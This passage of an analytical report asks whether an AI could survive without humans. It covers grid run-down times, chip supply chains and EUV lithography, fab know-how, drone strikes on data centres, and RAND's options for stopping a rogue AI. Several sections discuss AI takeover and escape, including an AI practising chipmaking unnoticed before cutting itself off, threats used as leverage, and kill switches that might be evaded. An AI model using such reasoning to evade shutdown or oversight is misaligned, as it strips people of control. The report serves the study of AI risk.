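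In a trial on machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, the system cut average repair time by 18.3% compared with the hand-written rules it replaced. It produced a diagnosis automatically in 93.9% of cases. Technicians still do the physical work, and Wen and colleagues say that waiting for a technician takes even longer than the tests. An AI that diagnosed every fault correctly would still need a person or a robot to remove the faulty part.

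Robots are starting to do some of the repair work in data centres. Meta is testing machines that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Two robots with two arms each have worked on cabling in Iowa since June 2025. tbreak reports that they are slower than technicians and need people to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could take over as much as 80% of some workloads. According to Techstrong IT, Meta has decided that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

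Microsoft's researchers grade the automation of data centre repairs from level 0, with no robots, to level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. They placed their own work between levels 2 and 3, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers*.

Redesigning data centres to suit robots may be easier than building robots that can work in existing ones. SoftBank (2025) has designed a rack without cables, in which servers connect automatically when a robot pushes them in. Data centres built this way could need far fewer technicians within a few years. The robots would still need spare parts and maintenance.

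### What grid workers do

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls make the small, fast corrections. People in control rooms decide which plants will run the next day, keep voltages within limits and reroute power when a line fails. Other workers trim trees, mend lines, replace transformers, run the power stations and deliver their fuel.

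Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's grid operator had a few dozen control-room staff live on site for weeks to keep them from catching the virus. A control room evidently needs few people, but the operator was unwilling to risk running it without them. Those staff also depended on plant operators, line crews and fuel suppliers working elsewhere to keep electricity flowing.

If all of these people stopped, power sources would drop out at different speeds:

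- *Gas* plants usually hold little or no gas on site. They could run for hours or days on the pressure left in the pipelines, and less if the compressors that maintain it lost power.
- *Coal* plants often have weeks of coal in the yard, but workers with bulldozers and conveyors have to move it to the bunkers that feed the boilers. A full bunker lasts for about a day at most.
- *Nuclear* reactors go 18 to 24 months between refuellings. Without operators, one would run until a fault or a disturbance on the grid triggered its automatic shutdown. It would then need power for cooling, and nobody would restart it.
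- *Hydroelectric* plants often run by remote control with nobody there. Some might keep going for weeks or months, until a blocked intake or a mechanical fault stopped them.
- *Solar and wind* farms need no fuel, but most of them synchronise their output to the grid and disconnect when it goes down.

A grid can fail while many of its power stations still work, because the stations depend on one another to keep the frequency and voltage steady.

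### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed with its full staff on duty. Oscillations had appeared in the European grid shortly before. Operators responded by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain, which raised the voltage, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The problems began to escalate at 12:32, and the whole system was down within 90 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of causes, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in Spain.

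Nobody can diagnose and correct a failure like that by hand in 90 seconds. Heise online lists a lack of automation among the reasons it spread, so automation would have helped more than extra staff on this timescale.

People mattered most in the recovery from the blackout in Spain and Portugal. It began at 12:44 with hydroelectric plants that can start without power from the grid, known as a black start, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Each plant energises nearby lines, creating a separate powered area called an island. Operators then add customers and other power stations gradually, because too large a step would shut everything down again. Spain had eight of these islands by 15:30, Power Peak Digest reports. Some of the first attempts failed, and some lines kept disconnecting.

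Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, reports that 99.95% of demand had power again by 07:00. Restoration took more than 15 hours, with trained staff, undamaged equipment and a working grid in neighbouring France.

An unstaffed grid might run for a while on its automatic controls, but after a complete collapse it would probably never restart. A collapse might come soon if people vanished, because demand would drop sharply and lightly loaded lines push voltages up, which is the kind of problem Spain had. An AI with access to the control systems could do some of the operators' work, but it would need a machine on site to clear a fallen tree or reset a jammed switch.

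### How long each kind of system would last

These estimates assume that everybody stops work at once, that the AI can restart its own software, and that it has no robots. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and the ranges are wide because nobody has tested this scenario.

| System | What would probably stop it | Run-down time |
|---|---|---|
| Large site on the public grid | The grid collapses, then the diesel runs out | A day to a month |
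| Large site with its own gas supply | The gas stops, or the engines and pumps need servicing | A few days to a year |
| A few old GPUs with solar panels and batteries | Parts fail in the servers, batteries or power electronics | A few months to ten years |

The grid-connected site would most likely lose grid power within a few days, though the grid could last two weeks in a region with plenty of hydroelectric power and some luck. The site's diesel would then last another day or two at full load. An AI that switched off nine-tenths of its computers could in theory stretch two days of fuel to nearly three weeks, but in practice it would last rather less because generators are inefficient at low load. If the generators failed to start, the batteries would be empty within minutes. Broken GPUs hardly matter over these periods, since even IBM's worst failure rate would remove only 5% of the machines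 in a month.

A site with its own power station can keep running after the grid collapses, but only for days if its gas comes through a public pipeline. With a private well or a very large store of fuel, it can run for as long as its machinery lasts. Large gas engines running continuously need fresh oil and other servicing within months, after a few thousand hours at most. The extra capacity that the IEA recommends would help, because the AI could keep some engines in reserve and start them as others failed. Cooling could fail before the engines, especially if it relied on evaporating mains water.

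The small solar-powered system gives up size so that it can run for longer. Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 16 of their used GPUs. Sixteen such GPUs and their servers might draw 6 kW. Supplying that power in a fairly sunny place would take about 80 ordinary solar panels, plus batteries for the night.

At the rate Cao and colleagues observed, 16 GPUs would have about seven incidents a year, one of which would need a new part. Without automatic restarts, the system might therefore stop within a couple of months. With them, it might run for about a year on average before a part broke, and could then continue with a smaller model on the GPUs that still worked. Sealed hardware could fail less often, judging by Microsoft's cylinder. Solar panels last for decades, but batteries and power electronics often wear out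 after about ten years. With nobody to fit them, spare parts don't help much unless they are already connected.

One claim in online forum debates about AI takeover is that power grids would collapse within days of people disappearing, and that an AI would have no power for its chips after two weeks at most. This is about right for a large site on the public grid, although carefully rationing diesel could keep it running longer. The claim doesn't hold for a machine with its own solar panels, as the person who made it conceded when an opponent pointed out that the AI under discussion ran on an off-grid solar panel.

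## Observed dependence: chips and the materials they are made from

An AI that ran on its own solar panels would still need new chips when the old ones failed, and no company or country makes AI accelerators by itself. Nvidia's B200, for example, contains two large processor chips and eight stacks of memory. Nvidia designed it but owns no chip factories. Companies in at least six countries supply the materials, machines and manufacturing.

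### From quartz to server

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz, a very common mineral. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, leaving silicon that is about 99% pure. A chemical plant converts this silicon into a liquid, distils it and turns it back into a solid with fewer than one foreign atom per billion. Manufacturers melt the purified silicon in a crucible, slowly pull out a single crystal and saw it into discs called wafers, usually 300 mm across.

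The crucible is also made of quartz, which has to be extremely pure or it would contaminate the melt. In Cotra's account of the supply chain, most high-purity quartz goes into these crucibles. Ordinary deposits can supply the silicon itself.

A fab then builds circuits on the wafer, layer by layer. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes the steps for each layer. The fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and projects a circuit pattern onto it, a step called lithography. It then bakes and develops the photoresist, etches away unwanted material, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and removes the leftover photoresist. Making a finished chip involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

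The memory comes from other fabs, which stack thin memory chips and connect them with vertical wires. A packaging plant mounts these stacks right beside the processors on a thin layer of wiring, so data can move between them fast enough. After the accelerators are tested, another factory fits them into servers.

| Stage | Main inputs | Capable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon | Quartz, carbon, hydrogen chloride, electricity | About half a dozen firms, mainly in Germany, the US and Japan |
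| Wafers | Purified silicon, quartz crucibles, argon | Five large firms: two in Japan and one each in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |
| Photoresist | Special polymers and solvents | A few firms, most of them Japanese |
| Lithography machines | Lasers, lenses or mirrors, precision motors | ASML (Netherlands) for the most advanced type; also Nikon and Canon (Japan) and a small Chinese industry for older types |
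| Deposition and etching machines | Vacuum pumps, valves, power supplies, special gases | Three very large firms (two American, one Japanese), several smaller ones and growing Chinese rivals |
| Advanced processors | Everything above, plus ultrapure water | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Much the same as processors | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
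| Advanced packaging | Processors, memory, wiring layers, insulating film | TSMC does most of it; a handful of others in Taiwan, South Korea and the US |
| Testing | Test machines and probes | Two main makers of test machines, in Japan and the US |
| Server assembly | Circuit boards, power supplies, cooling, network parts | Dozens of firms, many of them Taiwanese |

Competing companies often share a supplier further back in the supply chain, so some stages with several suppliers are less safe than they look. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, which gets all of its optics from one German company.

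### The hardest machine to copy

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. No lamp can produce this light, so ASML's machines fire a powerful laser at tiny droplets of tin crossing a near-vacuum, according to the company's *Our business strategy*. Each droplet explodes into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun and gives off EUV light. The latest commercial machines repeat this 60,000 times a second.

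Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers. The newsletter writer Winston counts about eleven reflections, each returning at most 70% of the light, so at most about 2% is left at the end (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02).

The optics in ASML's EUV machines come from Carl Zeiss SMT, which can build them at only two sites, both in Germany. In the newest version, called High-NA, the main optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, and the system that illuminates the pattern adds 25,000 parts and 6 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Zeiss spends months machining each mirror and checks the mirrors in a purpose-built vacuum chamber that has over 100,000 parts and weighs more than 150 tons.

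That is about as heavy as the lithography machine. Intel says each High-NA machine weighs more than 150 tons, and its first one travelled to Oregon in over 250 crates. A self-copying industry would have to make the machine, the test chamber and whatever tools the chamber requires. It would also have to make the laser. TRUMPF (2025), the German company that supplies it, says its newest model has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons.

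ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025. It buys about 80% of its materials and parts from suppliers, and says it has 5,100 suppliers in total. Many parts have only one source. ASML warns that if Zeiss couldn't make optics for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

The machines also need a lot of attention after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that installing Intel's machine would take 250 engineers about six months, not including calibration. ASML's support staff then work in shifts around the clock. ASML describes an engineer in Arizona who starts the day with a list of faults from the previous 12 hours. Local staff resolve about 95% of the problems, and specialists elsewhere help with the rest. ASML sends out 150,000 shipments of parts a year for all its machines, according to the logistics company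 DHL.

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is a good test of how hard these machines are to copy. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, describes a prototype finished in early 2025 using components from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people familiar with the project thought 2030 more realistic. The optics have been especially difficult, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

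In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says 90% of it is Chinese-made, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's progress was also slow. Its first prototype had a 1-watt source in 2010, and it took until 2018 to reach the 250 watts that chipmakers needed for volume production. China's progress suggests that an outsider can eventually copy the machine, but even with a full industrial economy to draw on, China has needed many years.

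### What a fab needs

A fab that makes the most advanced chips costs roughly 20 to 30 billion dollars. TSMC's first plan for three fabs in Arizona called for 65 billion dollars and about 6,000 employees, not counting suppliers' staff. The first fab needs about 18,000 cubic metres of water a day and recycles part of it.

One EUV machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, and EUV accounts for about 10% of a fab's consumption, according to Bits&Chips. A fab with 20 such machines would therefore draw about 230 MW on average, more than Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs does. TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025).

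Chip factories also need a very steady power supply. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas. Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers and didn't return to normal production until late March, even though its staff and equipment were still there.

A fab makes far more chips than a small population of AI systems would need. The 10,000 chips in the earlier illustration required about 1,670 replacements a year. If these are B200s, and a wafer yields 40 working processor chips, enough for 20 accelerators, the AI systems would need 84 wafers of processors a year, plus perhaps a few hundred of memory. If each processor wafer had 15 layers printed with EUV, a current ASML machine, which can expose 220 wafers an hour, would do all the EUV exposures for a year's processors in about six hours.

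The machine would stand idle for the other 8,754 hours of the year, but the AI would still need a whole one. It would also need at least one of every other essential machine in the fab, and the means to maintain them all. This is the main reason a small machine civilisation can't have a proportionally small chip industry.

The low demand would also make slow equipment good enough. ASML's 250-watt source allowed 125 wafers an hour, so a 15-watt source might allow seven or eight if speed scales with power. A machine with that source would still need working optics, but it could print the AI's processor wafers in about a week. No chipmaker could make a profit at that speed, though an AI replacing only its own hardware wouldn't need to.

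### When supplies ran short

*Neon.* Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines print most layers, even on advanced chips. Many of these machines use lasers filled mostly with neon. Two companies in Ukraine purified about half the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when both stopped. Neon prices rose to several times their earlier level.

Chipmakers held between a few weeks' and several months' supply of neon. Many had built up reserves and found other suppliers after a price spike in 2014. Chinese producers filled much of the gap, and some users recycled their gas. South Korea started looking for other sources and producing neon at home, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Chip output doesn't seem to have fallen noticeably for lack of neon. The gas comes from air, which contains only 18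 parts per million of it, so an airless moon would have no comparable source.

*High-purity quartz.* Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the quartz for crucibles; estimates of their share range from 70 to 90%. Both stopped work when Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024. One restarted about two weeks later and the other later that autumn. Wafer makers kept working because the mining companies and their customers had enough quartz in stock. The mines had little damage, and the stoppage was too short to show how well the industry could find a substitute.

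Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. On 28 February 2026 Iranian drones and missiles hit the Ras Laffan complex in Qatar, and about 30% of the world's helium supply disappeared within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Taiwan was especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

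Helium is hard to stockpile because it escapes from storage containers at about 1% a day, according to the research firm IDTechEx. If a fab has enough for S days of normal use and loses a fraction k of what remains each day, the stock lasts

T = ln(1 + kS) / k

If 1% of the remaining helium is lost each day, a 60-day stock lasts 47 days, a one-year stock about 154 days, and a ten-year stock just under a year. Underground storage works much better, and the US government kept a large reserve in Texas. It finished selling that system to a private company in 2024 (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

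In *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, Wang (2026) reported in July that the US had replaced Qatar as their main source of helium and other noble gases. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned exports in July. In late October, St. John described Qatar's exports as still severely curtailed.

Chip production seems to have held up. SK hynix said early on that it had enough helium, and TSMC expected no notable impact. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to output. An analyst quoted in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* said that in a longer shortage, chipmakers might use their helium for AI chips and make fewer of the less profitable kinds. A small fall in overall chip output could therefore have been hard to detect from the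 supply of AI accelerators.

Shortages of memory chips and advanced packaging came from growing demand, with no loss of supply. ASML reports that towards the end of 2025, orders for the two main kinds of memory chip increasingly exceeded what manufacturers could make. Manufacturers kept expanding, but AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and computers, who paid more or went without. From 2023, a shortage of advanced packaging had also limited deliveries of Nvidia's GPUs, until TSMC multiplied its packaging capacity.

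In each of these supply cuts, one input ran short while the rest of the world economy kept working. Buyers used their stocks, paid more or found another seller. An AI running the fabs alone would have no other seller, but it would also need much less. If it made only a hundredth as many chips, a store of photoresist or spare parts could last far longer, unless it spoiled first. Helium in leaky containers would still be gone within a year or so.

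### What people still do in a fab

Modern fabs handle wafers almost entirely by machine. Sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers travel on overhead rails, software routes them, and the processing machines load the wafers themselves. People clean and repair the machines, replace worn parts, install new equipment and work out why the share of good chips has dropped. Others look after the water, gas and chemical systems. This fits Lee's guess that most routine fab work is already automated, and that people stay because machines sometimes need fixing.

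AI is taking over some of the work of diagnosing faults in lithography machines. ASML, which makes these machines, uses AI to predict failures and is developing AI agents to find the causes of faults. Its machines have over 100,000 sensors and actuators, which supply plenty of data. Even so, ASML says newer systems such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise", and its engineers check the AI's suggestions.

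Fabs may also be easier to automate than the industries that supply them. Clara Collier, the interviewer in the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that there may be less incentive to train AI on the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do that work, since they wouldn't need separate training for every product.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

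Lee says restarting the fabs without their staff could take decades, though he presents this as a guess. It is worth taking seriously because small gaps in know-how multiply over a long process. If a chip needs 500 steps and each one succeeds 99.9% of the time, 61% of the chips work. At 99% per step, fewer than 1% work, so a new operator could understand every step fairly well and still produce almost no working chips.

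Even chipmakers don't always know which manufacturing details matter. Under Intel's Copy Exactly! policy, a new fab reproduces a successful one, even down to the length of its pipes, because any detail might affect the result. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab then achieved results comparable to TSMC's in Taiwan, so the knowledge can be transferred, but in this case that involved sending people who already had it.

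China's EUV project also relied on experienced people. It reportedly would not have been possible without the knowledge of former ASML engineers, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. This is stronger evidence than the Arizona delay, because the Chinese team apparently needed that knowledge even though it had ASML parts to take apart.

Even the original manufacturer can lose knowledge of how its machines work, but skilled engineers can sometimes recover it. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them still work. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation, reverse-engineer components and redesign electronics, partly because the engineers who knew the machines are retiring. The engineers doing this work had a working company and its suppliers to help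 them.

Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on fab work because automating it would be profitable. Lee wasn't sure it would be so profitable, as replacing the workers might not make a fab run much faster. Collier and Cotra thought the larger profit would come from building more fabs, which a shortage of trained people now limits. On that view, recording experts' knowledge becomes more valuable as experts become scarcer. ASML is already working with the French company Mistral AI to adapt AI models to its source code and documentation. This captures what engineers have written down, but learning what they do with their hands would require records of the work itself.

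Her other reply was that a very capable AI could learn by experiment. That is slow in chipmaking, where a full run from wafer to chip can take six months. The AI could test many variations in parallel, or practise a few steps at a time and get results within days. Simulation would help too. ASML thinks AI could cut the simulation time for one EUV component from 24 hours to seconds. But a simulation can only include effects that somebody has already understood and measured.

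The AI's existing chips would be failing while it learned. With the six-year mean life assumed earlier, 61% would still work after three years, 19% after ten and 4% after twenty. For Cotra's optimism to be justified, the AI would have to finish learning within the first several years, because after that it would have little computing power left to learn with.

An AI could avoid this race by practising before it cut itself off from people. AI Impacts argues that the AI would have to practise, since otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never tried. It adds that people would notice an AI making chips much more easily than an AI hiding its goals. The practice may be harder to notice if companies ask AI to run fabs, because it would then look like ordinary work.

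### How far older chips could replace new ones

An AI doesn't strictly need the most advanced chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of them. The V100, which Cao and colleagues used in their second-hand cluster, is older still. Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit calculations give a rough idea of the cost of going back:

| GPU | Process | Chips needed to match one B200 | Energy per calculation, compared with B200 |
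|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4 nm class, with EUV | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 7 nm, DUV only | 7 | 2.9 times |
| V100 | 12 nm, DUV only | 18 | 5.4 times |

These figures probably overstate how much more energy chips made with older processes need, since part of the gain in efficiency came from better designs that an AI could reuse. Google's first AI accelerator, from 2015, used a 28 nm process and could do 92 trillion 8-bit calculations a second on 75 watts. It needed only about four times as much energy per calculation as a B200.

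The old Google chip's slow memory was a much bigger handicap. A language model with 70 billion parameters has to read roughly 70 gigabytes of data to produce each token (a word or part of a word) if it stores each parameter in one byte. A B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, enough for about 114 tokens. Nine of Google's old chips could hold the same model, but together they could read only about 300 gigabytes a second, enough for about four tokens, and they would use roughly 17 times as much energy per token. An AI that went back to older technology would therefore lose more by giving up fast memory and advanced packaging than by giving up EUV.

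The penalty becomes severe with the technology of the mid-1990s, when transistors measured about 350 nanometres. A chip of the same size would hold a few thousand times fewer transistors and run at perhaps a tenth of the speed. The energy used each time a transistor switches is approximately

E = C × V²

where C is its capacitance, which shrinks with its size, and V is the voltage. Chips of that time ran at 3.3 volts, against about 0.75 now, which makes V² about 19 times larger. If C was about 20 times larger as well, each operation took nearly 400 times as much energy. Matching 10,000 B200s would then take hundreds of millions of chips and almost 4 GW, about twice the power of the largest AI data centre under construction.

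The most promising compromise is somewhere between 28 and 7 nanometres. Chips in this range can be made without the tin droplets and mirrors of EUV machines, but they still require modern DUV machines with very precise lenses. China has been working on these machines for years and began producing its own immersion DUV machines only in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It makes five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

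An AI that took over existing fabs wouldn't need to build new lithography machines soon. About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so with maintenance and parts, a machine can outlast several generations of the chips it makes. An AI on an asteroid would have to bring or build a lithography machine and the rest of the fab.

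## Case reports: who defends the infrastructure and who can switch it off

An AI running in somebody else's data centre benefits from protection that it doesn't control. Air-defence crews shoot down drones, coast guards monitor undersea cables, and police investigate sabotage. Government cyber agencies warn operators about hackers. Property law lets the owner of a stolen server claim it back, and insurers may pay to replace one that burns. All of this protects the owner's equipment whatever software it runs, and an owner who wanted to turn the AI off could ask the same police for help.

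### Data centres under attack

In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

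Six months later, AWS stopped trying to recover some of the data. Customers permanently lost whatever they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, and recovery in the other two zones was still incomplete. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the equipment but in September gave no completion date.

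Ukraine hit three Yandex data centres on 8, 9 and 11 October 2026, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and many of its everyday online services. Two of the sites shut down entirely. Meduza reports that the company had regularly practised running without one of its six data centres but had not prepared to lose three. People across Russia couldn't pay, order a taxi or read their email, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

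Early estimates suggested that repairs could take a long time. An industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) thought new equipment could take six months to arrive. Specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) feared that soot had got into Yandex's three supercomputers and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

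The outcome seems to have been better than that. On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and had been moved, but were not yet back online (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). By 10 November its engineers had restored access to 97.16% of customer data. The rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

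These are Yandex's own figures, and the company has an interest in looking resilient. If the figures are right, an AI on those supercomputers would have kept its hardware but stopped working for at least two weeks. It would also have needed people to find a building with enough power and cooling, dismantle the machines and drive them there.

Sometimes an attack leaves no equipment to move. A Russian ballistic missile hit a data centre of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup on 19 October, and the company said it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

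Data centres are hard to defend. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, points out that they are large, conspicuous, immobile, and costly and laborious to replace. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. An analyst told Fortune that Russia has too little air defence for its size. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground.

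Ukraine relies on American Patriot interceptors to protect its power grid from ballistic missiles, and Fortune reports that the war with Iran has drained the stockpile. An AI that controlled every radar and launcher in a country would still run out of interceptors unless a factory kept making them.

### Cables, grids and the law

On 25 December 2024 a ship's anchor damaged Estlink 2, a power cable under the Gulf of Finland. Finnish authorities boarded the tanker they suspected, the *Eagle S*, within about a day. The Finnish and Estonian grid operators restored the cable on 20 June 2025, almost six months later. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction over damage outside its territorial waters.

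Taiwan had more success in court. In June 2025 it jailed a Chinese captain for three years for cutting a data cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands that February. Legal protection for a cable therefore depends partly on where the damage happens.

Damage on land can be quicker to repair. Arsonists burned high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026, cutting off about 45,000 households, and the city's grid company restored power by 7 January. The company had trained crews, road access and a functioning economy to buy from. Ukrainian crews repair a grid that Russia keeps attacking, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace.

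Ordinary property insurance usually doesn't pay to repair war damage. Martin notes that cover for data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive. On the day of the third strike, Yandex updated its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks, leaving customers to bear their own losses. Even an operator with money for repairs may be unable to buy the parts. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, which Russia can't easily replace.

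The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates national cyber defence but lacks clear authority to direct other government bodies in a crisis, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out a data centre design to protect AI models from hostile states. The design relies on strict separation between systems and one-way data links. RAND says operators could build such centres now with proven technology.

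### An AI that wakes inside a defence network

Films often give the AI its own army. In *The Terminator* (1984), a US defence computer called Skynet becomes hostile and starts a nuclear war. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch missiles unless people obey.

An AI that controlled a real defence network would gain protection against some kinds of attack, and its threats could make people afraid to cut its power. The network would not provide mines, fabs, repair crews or replacement transformers. The weapons would also need maintenance, and US military bases get most of their electricity from the civilian grid. If the AI carried out a nuclear threat, it could destroy the industry that makes its chips.

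*Colossus* is more realistic than *The Terminator* about an AI's dependence on people, because its computer forces them to keep working for it. Skynet has automated factories after a nuclear war, but the film never explains who built them or where their parts come from. An AI that relied on threats would still depend on people, and they would have good reason to work slowly or sabotage repairs. A military role would also make its data centres more attractive targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military.

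Official policy is meant to keep an AI from getting this kind of control:

- *United States, nuclear weapons.* The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out such a decision.
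- *United States and China.* In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification.
- *United States, other weapons.* A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

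The Soviet Union came closest to the fictional arrangement with Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, though most accounts put a human crew in its chain of command. Policies that reserve launch orders for humans make the films' starting point less likely, but they can't guarantee that the computers are secure. They also allow AI to analyse warnings and recommend targets, so an AI could influence a decision without having the authority to make it.

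### Switching off a rogue AI

Stopping an AI in a single known data centre is fairly simple if the operator cooperates, because the operator can stop the software or disconnect the power. AI companies are also building emergency shutoffs into their systems, but researchers don't yet know whether these would stop an AI designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

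In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined a much harder case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. He chose three responses that the US might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and on a global scale.

| Option | What it would reach | Cost to people | Vermeer's assessment |
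|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics | A strong pulse over about 100,000 km² per explosion, so about 150 explosions for a tenth of the world's land | Severe damage to power, communications and computers; other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack and retaliate | Uncertain effect, and probably not viable |
| A global internet shutdown | The AI's ability to spread and coordinate, but not the copies already running | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | Very hard to do without other countries, and unlikely to be complete |
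| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or remove it | Computers the rogue AI has occupied | Less physical damage, but people might lose control of the tools as well | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Joshua Keating sums up the study's message as "we are woefully unprepared" for the worst cases.

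This verdict weakens the dependence argument less than it may seem to, because Vermeer's scenario involves an AI that might be able to survive without human maintainers, which today's AI systems can't do. His study shows how much people could hurt themselves by trying to stop an AI everywhere at once, but not that they would be unable to stop today's systems.

He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. Identifying them may be difficult. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of RAND exercises, participants advised a fictional US president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The report on the exercises lists proper attribution among the main needs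 that emerged.

### Why leverage has to be selective

People can use an AI's dependence on infrastructure as leverage only if they can withdraw that infrastructure selectively. Suppose an AI runs in a 100 MW data centre in a region that uses 5,000 MW. If the grid operator blacks out the whole region, 98% of the lost power would have gone to other users. Disconnecting the line that serves only the data centre avoids this, but the AI could keep running until the site's batteries and generators also stopped.

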